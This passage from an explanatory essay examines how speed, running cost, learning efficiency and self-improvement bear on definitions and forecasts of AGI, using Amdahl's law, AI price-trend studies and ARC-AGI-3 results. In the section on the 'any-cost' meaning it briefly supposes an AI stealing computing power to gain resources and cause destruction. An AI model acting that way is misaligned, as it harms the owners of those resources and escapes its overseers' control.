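| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

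In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models. The scores are therefore well out of date as a description of the best AI, but they still show how the measure works.

The speed score comes from ten tests worth 1% each:

- finding a target in a text or image
- comparing two things
- reading
- writing
- arithmetic
- reacting to one expected signal
- reacting to one of several possible signals
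- noticing small differences
- making quick comparisons
- moving a pointer

Both models passed only reading, writing and arithmetic. Khoja and Hiscott explain that GPT-5 was much faster than people at these but slower at some tasks involving sound, images or computer use. They expect ordinary engineering to close the gap.

Speed is on the list because Hendrycks and colleagues adapted a theory of human intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches their speed category to two abilities in that theory, processing speed and reaction time. But a reaction test is a poor measure of how long a machine takes to do a job. A system could respond instantly to every signal and still spend a month on a report. The tests also give no extra credit for superhuman speed, so the matched system and the fast and cheap system would get the same marks.

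The slow system would lose all ten marks for speed. It would probably lose others too, because six marks depend on producing ideas and words fluently, one on scanning images quickly, and part of another three on conversing without long delays. It could therefore score no more than about 83% despite having a professional's full range of abilities. Speed made little difference to GPT-5's score, which would have been 60% (54 out of 90) instead of 57% without that category.

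Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and recommend reporting all ten scores because the total can hide a crippling weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, under which a system with excellent speed and no long-term memory counts the same as one with excellent knowledge and no speed. He thinks a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence, so the two failures are not equivalent. His view is supported by the fact that a slow system could eventually finish a long project that a fast system with no lasting memory might never manage.

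The pass mark also affects forecasts. Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. A model with full marks on everything else would still need half the speed marks to reach 95%. A forecaster who would call a model AGI even if it failed every speed test might reasonably predict an earlier date.

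### A one-week project

Suppose a professional finishes a project in a 40-hour week, while a slow AI system needs 4,000 hours. That is about two years at 40 hours a week, or five and a half months if the system runs day and night. The delay might not matter for a history of the Roman Empire, but a response to a cyberattack would arrive too late to be useful.

Running many copies at once can recover some of the lost time, depending on how much of the project they can divide among themselves. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit:

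Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that copies can do at the same time, and N is the number of copies. The remaining share, 1 − p, has to happen in sequence, so extra copies do not shorten it. The table applies the formula to the 4,000-hour project.

| Share that copies can divide | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,020 hours | About 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
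| 90% | 436 hours | About 400 hours | 400 hours |
| 99% | About 80 hours | About 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 100% | 40 hours | 24 minutes | No lower limit |

If an AI works 100 times more slowly than a professional, a hundred copies can match the professional on a 40-hour project only if they can divide all of the work, as they might if it consisted of translating thousands of unrelated letters. If even 1% of the work must be done in sequence, the hundred copies take about twice as long as the professional, and adding more copies can't bring the time below 40 hours. Extra copies barely speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. They don't speed up a conversation either. A thousand copies could serve a thousand callers at once, but each caller would wait more than three minutes for an answer that a person would give in two seconds.

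These figures are optimistic because Amdahl's law leaves out the time copies spend coordinating and checking each other's work. Idle copies may also cost money. The slow system costs 50 cents per hour of running time, so the project costs $2,000 if the operator pays only for useful work, but $21,800 if all 100 copies run for the full 436 hours in the 90% case.

Copies can also help by trying different approaches in parallel. If a researcher would normally try nine methods that fail before finding one that works, ten copies could try all ten at the same time. But the copy with the working method would still have to carry it out at a hundredth of human speed.

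Amdahl's law limits fast systems too, because some parts of a project do not depend on thinking speed. Suppose 8 of the professional's 40 hours are spent waiting for a laboratory test. The fast and cheap system would finish the other 32 hours of work in 64 minutes, but would still have to wait 8 hours for the test. The project would take just over 9 hours, so the system would be about 4.4 times as fast as the professional instead of 30 times. Doubling the system's speed would save only another 32 minutes.

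## Cost: doing the work versus doing it affordably

Someone who runs a hundred copies of a slow AI to save time has to pay for all hundred. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the running cost, which many definitions of strong AI don't limit.

### Two meanings of "human-level"

*Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asks whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for $10 billion a year is "human-level", or whether it must also be "human-priced". People use the term both ways. AI that is human-level at any cost can do what a person can do, however slow or expensive it is. AI that is human-level at human cost can do it for no more than the person's wage. AI Impacts adds that the second kind must be usable in the same situations as a person, so a system that is cheap enough but slow would often not meet this definition.

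Katja Grace of AI Impacts warned that people often imagine human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at human cost arriving together, apparently because they have never distinguished the two. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), Grace argued that the any-cost version could plausibly come years earlier and should arguably be much less exciting economically.

AI Impacts applies each meaning to different questions. Human cost is the relevant standard for whether AI will replace workers, make the economy grow very fast, or let AI companies speed up their own research by legitimate means. The costly system would do none of these. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in late 2026, which would pay for only four such researchers.

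The any-cost meaning suits questions about how people will react to human-level AI, and whether such an AI would use illicit means to gain resources and cause destruction. A government might well change its policies if it learned that a machine could do everything its officials do, even if it could afford only one such machine. An AI that steals computing power does not have to pay for it, though this example works better for a moderately expensive system than for one that costs $10 billion a year, which would have to steal about as much computing as Anthropic pays for in three months.

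### Whether a price belongs in the definition

The main argument for including a price in the definition is that most people who ask about strong AI want to know when it will affect them, and an unaffordable machine mostly won't. There are already small examples of AI that can do a task, but not affordably. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. At $50 an hour, that would buy 60 hours of a professional's time.

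One argument against a price condition is that it makes "strong AI" depend on human wages. The matched system, at $50 an hour, meets the condition where professionals earn $50 but costs five times too much where the same work pays $10. Wages can also change in response to AI. If thousands of matched systems competed with accountants and pushed accountants' pay down to $30 an hour, the systems would no longer meet the definition. A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the wage in advance, for example at the 2025 average for a given country.

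Prices also differ from costs. A company can sell its AI at a loss to attract customers, or charge far more than the AI costs to run while it has no competitors. If strong AI is defined by the price to customers, a temporary discount could therefore make a system qualify even though it costs no less to run.

People who wait for affordable AI may get too little warning. A system that can do the work but costs more than a human would be strong evidence that cheaper versions were coming, but it wouldn't meet the threshold in a forecast about human cost. This is a reason to forecast both when AI will be able to do the work and when it will do so at human cost, but not to leave price out of either forecast.

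### How definitions word the condition

AI Impacts surveys experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a looser price limit and a more detailed standard of ability. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

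- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
- Its inference cost is "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

For a task that takes a professional eight hours and costs $400, the HLMI definition requires an AI to do the work for less than $400, and the Forecasting Research Institute allows up to $2,000. The costly system, at $40 million, costs 100,000 times the HLMI limit and 20,000 times the Institute's. The matched system costs exactly $400, which is well within the Institute's limit but just misses the HLMI limit, which it would meet at $399. It also fails both definitions' ability requirements, because it only equals an ordinary professional and both require it to do better.

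"Equivalent human labor" has to mean the labour needed to do the same work, not the same number of hours. Otherwise the slow system would seem to cost a hundredth of the professional's wage per hour, although the task would still cost $400. The Institute fixes human performance at its 2025 level but doesn't specify a year for wages, so its cost limit could still rise or fall if AI changed what people earn.

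Neither definition lets a low price make up for poor work. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. These machines would still not be HLMI. A definition based only on value for money would be too broad. AI Impacts observes that companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope would count as superhuman.

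### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

If the first AI with the full range of human abilities is too expensive, how soon it becomes affordable depends on how quickly its price falls. In 2014, AI Impacts noted that few computer applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested a short wait. But it thought an early human-level system might also be much slower than a person, and concluded that nobody could usefully estimate the delay. There is now much more data on AI prices, but none of it comes from a system with the full range of human abilities.

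AI companies usually charge by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 (*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*). Prices fell much faster for some levels of performance than for others. Matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That price fell roughly nineteenfold each year.

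Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a job, though, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves and a model uses three times as many tokens, the job costs 50% more. Gundlach and colleagues therefore measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, taking past prices from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

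log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × t

Here "price" is the cost of running the benchmark, "performance" is the model's score on an adjusted scale, and t is the date in years. β₂ measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score. With natural logarithms, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so a β₂ of −2.3 means the price falls about tenfold each year.

The price of a given score fell by an estimated factor of about five to ten each year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The programming estimate is shaky because it rests on only 19 models, compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The estimates also leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. With every model included, the falls were smaller by almost a factor of two.

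Part of the fall in price came from competition, which cuts profit margins. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the computing costs. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure for GPQA Diamond, a 3.2-fold fall a year (90% confidence interval about 1.5 to 6.8), and puts the hardware contribution at about 1.3-fold. Multiplying the two gives a fall of roughly fourfold a year, excluding the effect of shrinking margins.

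Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman found a faster fall in a September 2026 report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks, taking into account how many tokens it used. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. An OpenAI model from the first half of 2025 cost about 30 cents per question to get 81% of GPQA Diamond right, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for about 0.04 cents per question.

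The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls more slowly as time passes. On average across the five benchmarks, it dropped by 66% a quarter when a model first reached the score, but by only 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and fivefold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that this is because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive, but they did not test this explanation.

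### A much slower estimate

In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Zhu, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, found that prices fell far more slowly. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a single scale of capability based on many benchmarks, and estimated how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40%, or a factor of 1.7, a year, and it did not fall at all in the last six months.

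Most of the difference comes from what Zhu set out to measure. Emberson and Roodman imagine a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones that such a buyer would ignore. The cheapest adequate model is the right one for judging whether an AI could do a job for less than a wage, because one affordable system is enough. But the choice of models doesn't explain the whole difference, since even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than other researchers report.

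Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which is closer to what an employer would pay, but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume the number had been the same in earlier months. The sample also included just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so Zhu acknowledges that it is too limited to test Epoch AI's result.

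### The newest systems cost more

The best available AI performance is getting more expensive, even as the price of matching older models falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the leading models rose threefold to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The first AI with the full range of human abilities will probably be one of these leading models, so it would be expensive at first and get cheaper later.

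Rising spending affects how forecasters should extend past trends. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost rose about half as fast as scores at any cost. If that pattern applied to human work in general, an ability that was two years away at any cost would be four years away at today's running cost. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and programming, so the two dates might be close together in fields like these.

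In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord looked for the same problem in longer jobs. He calculated what AI systems cost per hour of human work they replace, using a METR chart of how each model's 50% time horizon grows with spending on computing. He found that each model is most cost-effective at a certain task length, beyond which its hourly cost climbs steeply.

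| | Cost per hour of human work | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | Any |
| GPT-5 | $13 | About 45 minutes |
| GPT-5 | $120 | 2 hours |
| o3, at its best value | $40 | Shorter than 1.5 hours |
| o3, at its limit | $350 | 1.5 hours |

On these figures, o3 already cost more than a person on the longest tasks it could do, and it failed half of them. Ord concluded that METR's trend might show when an ability becomes possible, but that it would become economical only later. He warned against relying heavily on the comparison with human pay, because METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and might have been several times too high.

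One reply is that longer tasks cost more, whoever does them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that what matters is the AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost. If a model does a one-hour task for $10 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $80, the cost has risen eightfold, but each task still costs a twelfth of what it would with an engineer paid $120 an hour. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though it illustrates the argument with invented data. The reply does not fully answer Ord, who found that costs rose even after he divided them by task length. It also does not explain the rising benchmark costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured, since the questions stayed the same.

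Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues instead that the high costs are real but temporary. Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, so he could not show how much cheaper the same ability became afterwards. For example, in April 2025 o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months.

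Ord and Epoch AI are therefore mostly describing different parts of the same process. A new ability can cost too much to be worth using when it first appears, then become cheap within a few years. Grace accused people of confusing the date an ability first appears with the date it becomes cheap.

The delay could also be zero. Every model in Ord's chart cost less per hour than the engineer on the tasks it was best at, and a system that first reached the full human range at such a price would meet both definitions at once. Cost may not be what limits current systems, though. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it had given real work tasks to six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees.

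### How long until the price reaches a wage

If the price falls by the same factor every year, the wait is easy to calculate:

Years = log(R / k) / log(f)

R is the system's starting cost as a multiple of human cost, k is the multiple that the definition allows, and f is the factor by which the price falls each year. k is 1 if the definition requires the system to match human cost, and 5 under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. If a system starts at 1,000 times human cost and prices fall tenfold a year, it matches human cost in log(1,000) / log(10) = 3 years. The table assumes that prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year, the range that Gundlach and colleagues found and that Epoch AI also considers roughly right.

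| Starting cost | Years to human cost, fivefold fall | Years to human cost, tenfold fall | Years to 5 times human cost, fivefold fall | Years to 5 times human cost, tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 times human | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 times human (the costly system) | 7.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 |

Raising the cost limit from human cost to five times human cost brings the date forward by only one year if prices fall fivefold annually, and by about eight months if they fall tenfold, however expensive the system is at first. Removing the limit entirely brings the date forward by anywhere from zero to seven years in this table.

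How fast costs fall also makes a large difference. A system at 1,000 times human cost would need about five years to reach parity at the fourfold rate that excludes shrinking profit margins, and more than thirteen at the rate of Zhu's index.

A slowdown in how fast costs fall matters mainly for very expensive systems. Suppose the quarterly drop in cost shrinks steadily from 66% to 32% over the first two years, as in Epoch AI's data, and then stays at 32%. The system at 1,000 times human cost would match human cost in about 2.7 years, the same as if costs fell thirteenfold every year. The more expensive system would take about 5.7 years instead of 4.5, because it would still cost far more than a human when the fastest drops were over.

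### What the calculation assumes

The cheaper system has to be as capable as the original. Developers often cut costs by training a small model to imitate a large one, and Epoch AI notes that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere and seem more brittle. Strong general abilities may also require a minimum model size. The price of answering exam questions could then keep falling for years while the price of a dependable AI lawyer or engineer hardly changed.

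Prices also have to keep falling. The measurements cover three years at most, and competition will stop lowering prices once sellers have little profit left to give up. At the 49% annual improvement reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, cheaper hardware alone would take about 17 years to cut prices a thousandfold. The short waits in the table therefore depend on several more years of rapid improvement in algorithms.

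Finally, the formula includes only the price of running the AI. Suppose a system attempts the professional's $400 task and succeeds half the time, and a person must check each attempt, which takes two hours and costs $100. If every retry has the same chance of success and the checker never misses a failure, a finished task costs, on average, twice as much as one attempt plus one check. When the AI's price has fallen to $400 per attempt, the finished task still costs $1,000. If that price kept falling tenfold a year, the total would reach $400 about seven months later. If each check took four hours and cost $200, the total could never fall below $400, even if the AI were free.

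## Learning efficiency: how little practice a new skill takes

Learning efficiency is the ability to acquire a new skill from little experience. Some systems need far more practice than others to learn a new kind of work. Running speed and running cost, by contrast, describe how a system does work it already knows how to do. People often confuse learning efficiency with low running cost because they call both "efficiency".

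A system can run efficiently without learning efficiently, and vice versa. If the slow system needed no more lessons than a person, it would still take more than 20 years to finish a one-year apprenticeship. If the fast and cheap system needed 30 times as much practice as a person, its speed would make up the difference when it could practise in a simulation, but if it had to practise on real patients, it would still need 30 times as many of them.

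Some researchers believe intelligence is learning efficiency. If they are right, a system could have all of a professional's skills and still not be strong AI.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". He points out that we can safely infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its developers may have supplied the skill through code or training data.

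The definition has four main terms:

- Scope is the set of tasks that the system can learn to do well enough and that have some value to whoever is measuring it.
- Priors are the useful information about a task that the system has before it starts learning.
- Experience is the useful new information that it receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the system must go beyond what worked in practice to do well in the test. It is zero if the simplest method that worked in practice also works in the test.

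For each task, Chollet's formula is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version weights each task by its value and averages the results over the whole scope. Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, priors and experience as fractions of the information in the shortest program that can do the task. Generalisation difficulty and priors range from 0 to 1, but experience can exceed 1 if the system needs to receive the same information repeatedly.

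Suppose two programs take ten lessons in a new card game and then play hands unlike any in the lessons. Both start with a fifth of the information they need, such as how turns work, and the lessons contain the rest. The first program learns the game in one pass through the lessons. The second needs ten passes because it retains nothing until the last one. A third program takes no lessons because its developer has already given it a complete strategy. All three then play equally well, so each has a skill of 1.

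| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |

The fast learner scores about eight times as much as the slow learner. The ratio is less than ten because priors also count toward the score, and both learners have the same priors. The pre-programmed player scores nothing because it never had to deal with anything new.

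Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody could calculate these scores exactly for a real system. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and designing tests, and says it is not the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that learning efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it.

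The formula leaves out time, energy, the risks a system takes while learning, and the computation needed to learn a skill or to use it afterwards, the last of which is part of running cost. Chollet lists these as possible additions, but he left them out because he thought the efficient use of information was the most useful goal for AI research at the time. If the costly system learned as well as the fast learner, its cost of $10 billion a year would not lower its score. Chollet is therefore stricter than Legg and Hutter about practice but just as lenient about speed and price.

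### Intelligence as coping with limits

Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, makes limits part of the definition. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity of a system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By "insufficient" he means that the system doesn't know a perfect method for solving its problems, or doesn't have the time to carry one out. He sets three conditions:

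- The system is finite, so it has to decide how to use its limited speed and memory.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late.
- It is open to any task that it can take in, even one beyond its current skills.

The last condition makes Wang's view more demanding than bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's account of how people make decisions with limited time and information. A system could cope with those limits by accepting only tasks it can already handle, but Wang doesn't allow this.

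He also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about leaving resource limits out of the definition. Every intelligence test he knows of has a stated or implied time limit. He adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility, which is basically what AIXI does. He concludes that their definition describes something different, though he doesn't consider it wrong.

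However, Wang doesn't specify how fast or cheap a system has to be, only that it must use the resources it has well. The slow system could qualify if it gave a rough answer in time instead of a perfect one too late. A much faster machine that only followed fixed procedures would have no intelligence at all. Wang also counts a system as adapting if it adjusts sensibly to its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the change makes things worse. A forecaster who used his definition would therefore have to add a standard of performance as well as any limit on speed or price.

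### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) want to keep the emphasis on learning but drop the word "general". Their proposed goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It need not have mastered all these tasks already. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

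They argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player in history, plays far worse than programs that aren't particularly hard to write. They suggest that we think of ourselves as general because we don't notice all the things we can't do. They also argue that no machine could be good at everything. A system that split a finite amount of energy across an infinite number of tasks would have almost none for each, so a specialist would beat it. They expect separate AIs for tasks such as protein folding and folding laundry.

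Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a brain by what it could do with unlimited resources or by what it can do with the resources it has, which resembles the disagreement over whether human-level AI may be slow and expensive.

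Most forecasters define AGI as AI that can do the tasks humans do, not every possible task, so the argument about infinite tasks doesn't rule it out. Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling such an AI "general", but the name doesn't affect when it will arrive.

Their measure also leaves open whether "speed" means hours or amount of practice. They approve of self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Such a program might master a game overnight by playing millions of rounds, which would be fast in hours but very inefficient by Chollet's measure.

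### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

Chollet based a series of tests on his definition, beginning with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". In the first two versions, each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

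ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the cost per task beside the score, which adds running cost to a test of learning. A system that solved the puzzles by trying a huge number of rules could get a high score, but the chart would show how much that cost.

The third version measures learning more directly. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test consists of simple games on a grid, with no instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The score for each level depends on how many actions an AI takes compared with a typical successful human player:

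Level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets only 25% of the credit, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). The extra credit for beating the human is capped.

The Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this "action efficiency" with learning efficiency. Its *ARC-AGI-3* also treats the number of actions as a single measure of data, time, computation and risk. The number of actions is a reasonable measure of data and risk, because every action gives the player information and may lead to a loss. But it doesn't measure time or computation, because the game waits for the player and reasoning doesn't count as an action. An AI could think for a week between moves without lowering its score. The slow, costly and matched systems would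 therefore get the same score if they made the same moves.

The score also leaves out practice before the test, which Chollet's formula would count as priors. The Foundation suspects that such practice affected results on the earlier versions. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt had not explained which number stood for which colour. This suggests its training data included a lot of ARC data. To make preparation harder, the Foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 private and designed them to be unlike the public ones.

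### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model. The scores differed because of the "harness", the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it remembers.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between moves | Notes that the model chooses to keep | The model's earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed |
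| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

The Foundation's target was human-level action efficiency, averaged over games the AI had never seen. Astra met it with the adapter but not with the standard harness. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it could finish the games.

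OpenAI had argued for this kind of memory in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long records raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is sound, because human players remember why they made their last move and OpenAI's customers use its models with these memory features switched on.

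The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison uses Astra's score on the standard harness, which was 62.7%.

A harness may also contain its designers' understanding of the games. One specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter is less likely to have this problem because it uses general memory features that any developer can use, so its score is better evidence of what Astra can learn in normal use. But if a forecasting question asks when AI will learn these games as efficiently as people and doesn't specify what the surrounding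 software may do, the same model could be judged to have met that standard or not.

Astra's 99.9% run, however, cost about $342 per game when divided evenly among the 55 games in the set, or roughly 19 to 27 times as much as a person. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. It suggests that a closer comparison with AI is the electricity a brain uses, worth less than a tenth of a cent per game, though nobody can hire a person at that price. On this test, Astra needed less practice than people but exceeded both a human-cost limit and the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times human cost.

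Better learning can reduce running costs, though. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, yet the maximum-effort run cost about $12,000 less. One likely reason is that a model wastes fewer moves when it learns a game sooner.

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most people who finish one do so within minutes. Success at them is weak evidence that a system could learn a profession, where the goals are often unclear and feedback may take months.

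### Whether a system with every skill needs to learn

An employer who needs an accountant may not care how the accountant learned the job. If an AI already has every useful skill, slow learning seems to be a problem only for its developers, who can spread the cost of training over many copies. If teaching an AI a skill costs $10 million and 10,000 copies use it, the cost is $1,000 per copy, compared with perhaps $50,000 for a person to learn the same skill.

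Wang accepts part of this objection. He says that when the environment hardly changes, a system with fixed abilities is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues similarly about evolution that in a stable environment, general intelligence wastes energy an animal could use to grow or reproduce.

The usual reply is that laws, software and customers keep changing, and people invent jobs that did not exist when the AI was trained. If new tasks replaced a tenth of those in a job each year, a system that started with every skill but could learn nothing new could do only about 59% of the job after five years (0.9^5). Goldfeder and colleagues add that nobody could test a system on every skill, because the list is endless.

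Developers could retrain the system every year so it never fell below 90%. This might be enough for widely used skills, but not for skills few people need. If only five copies use a company's unusual billing system, the same $10 million of training costs $2 million per copy. The company may also have too few examples to train on, whereas a new employee could learn the billing system in a week by asking colleagues.

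The reply therefore shows that an AI needs some ability to learn if it is to keep doing all human work, but not that it has to learn from as little practice as a person. The effect on the forecast date depends on whether learning efficiency is required in addition to breadth or instead of it. Adding a requirement cannot bring the date forward. But if the ability to learn professional skills replaces breadth, an AI could count as AGI before it has learned to do any job.

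## Self-improvement: whether general AI must speed up AI research

An AI with a professional's full range of abilities could do the job of an AI researcher. It might then help design a better AI, which could help design a better one still. The statistician Good (1965) gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, it could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else.

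Applied to AGI, the argument has three premises:

1. A general AI can do AI research.
2. When it does, AI research speeds up.
3. The gains compound, because each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next.

Good's machine is superhuman by definition. AGI may only match people, which makes it harder to show that research would speed up.

### The ability to do research

A broadly capable AI can do AI research even if it is slow or expensive, because the work is mostly non-physical.

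However, an AI that only matched the median adult might not be able to do AI research, and a definition that requires competence at only most tasks might not include AI research. The premise is certain to hold only if "general" means matching trained professionals in every occupation, including AI research.

### Why speed and cost matter

To speed up research, an AI must also add noticeably to the work people already do. Suppose an AI company employs 1,000 researchers. The costly system would add the equivalent of one more for $10 billion a year, increasing the research staff by 0.1%. The company would then have less to spend on chips for experiments, so running the system would probably slow its research.

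The matched system costs as much as a person, so replacing the staff with it would change little. Adding copies would help, because skilled researchers are scarce and the company could run as many copies as it could pay for. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed this possibility in 1985, and the philosopher David Chalmers calls it a "population explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010). Copies of the slow system would be less useful, because many experiments have to happen in sequence.

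A faster AI helps more, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa (2026) uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Speed-up of AI research = (speed-up of researchers' work)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

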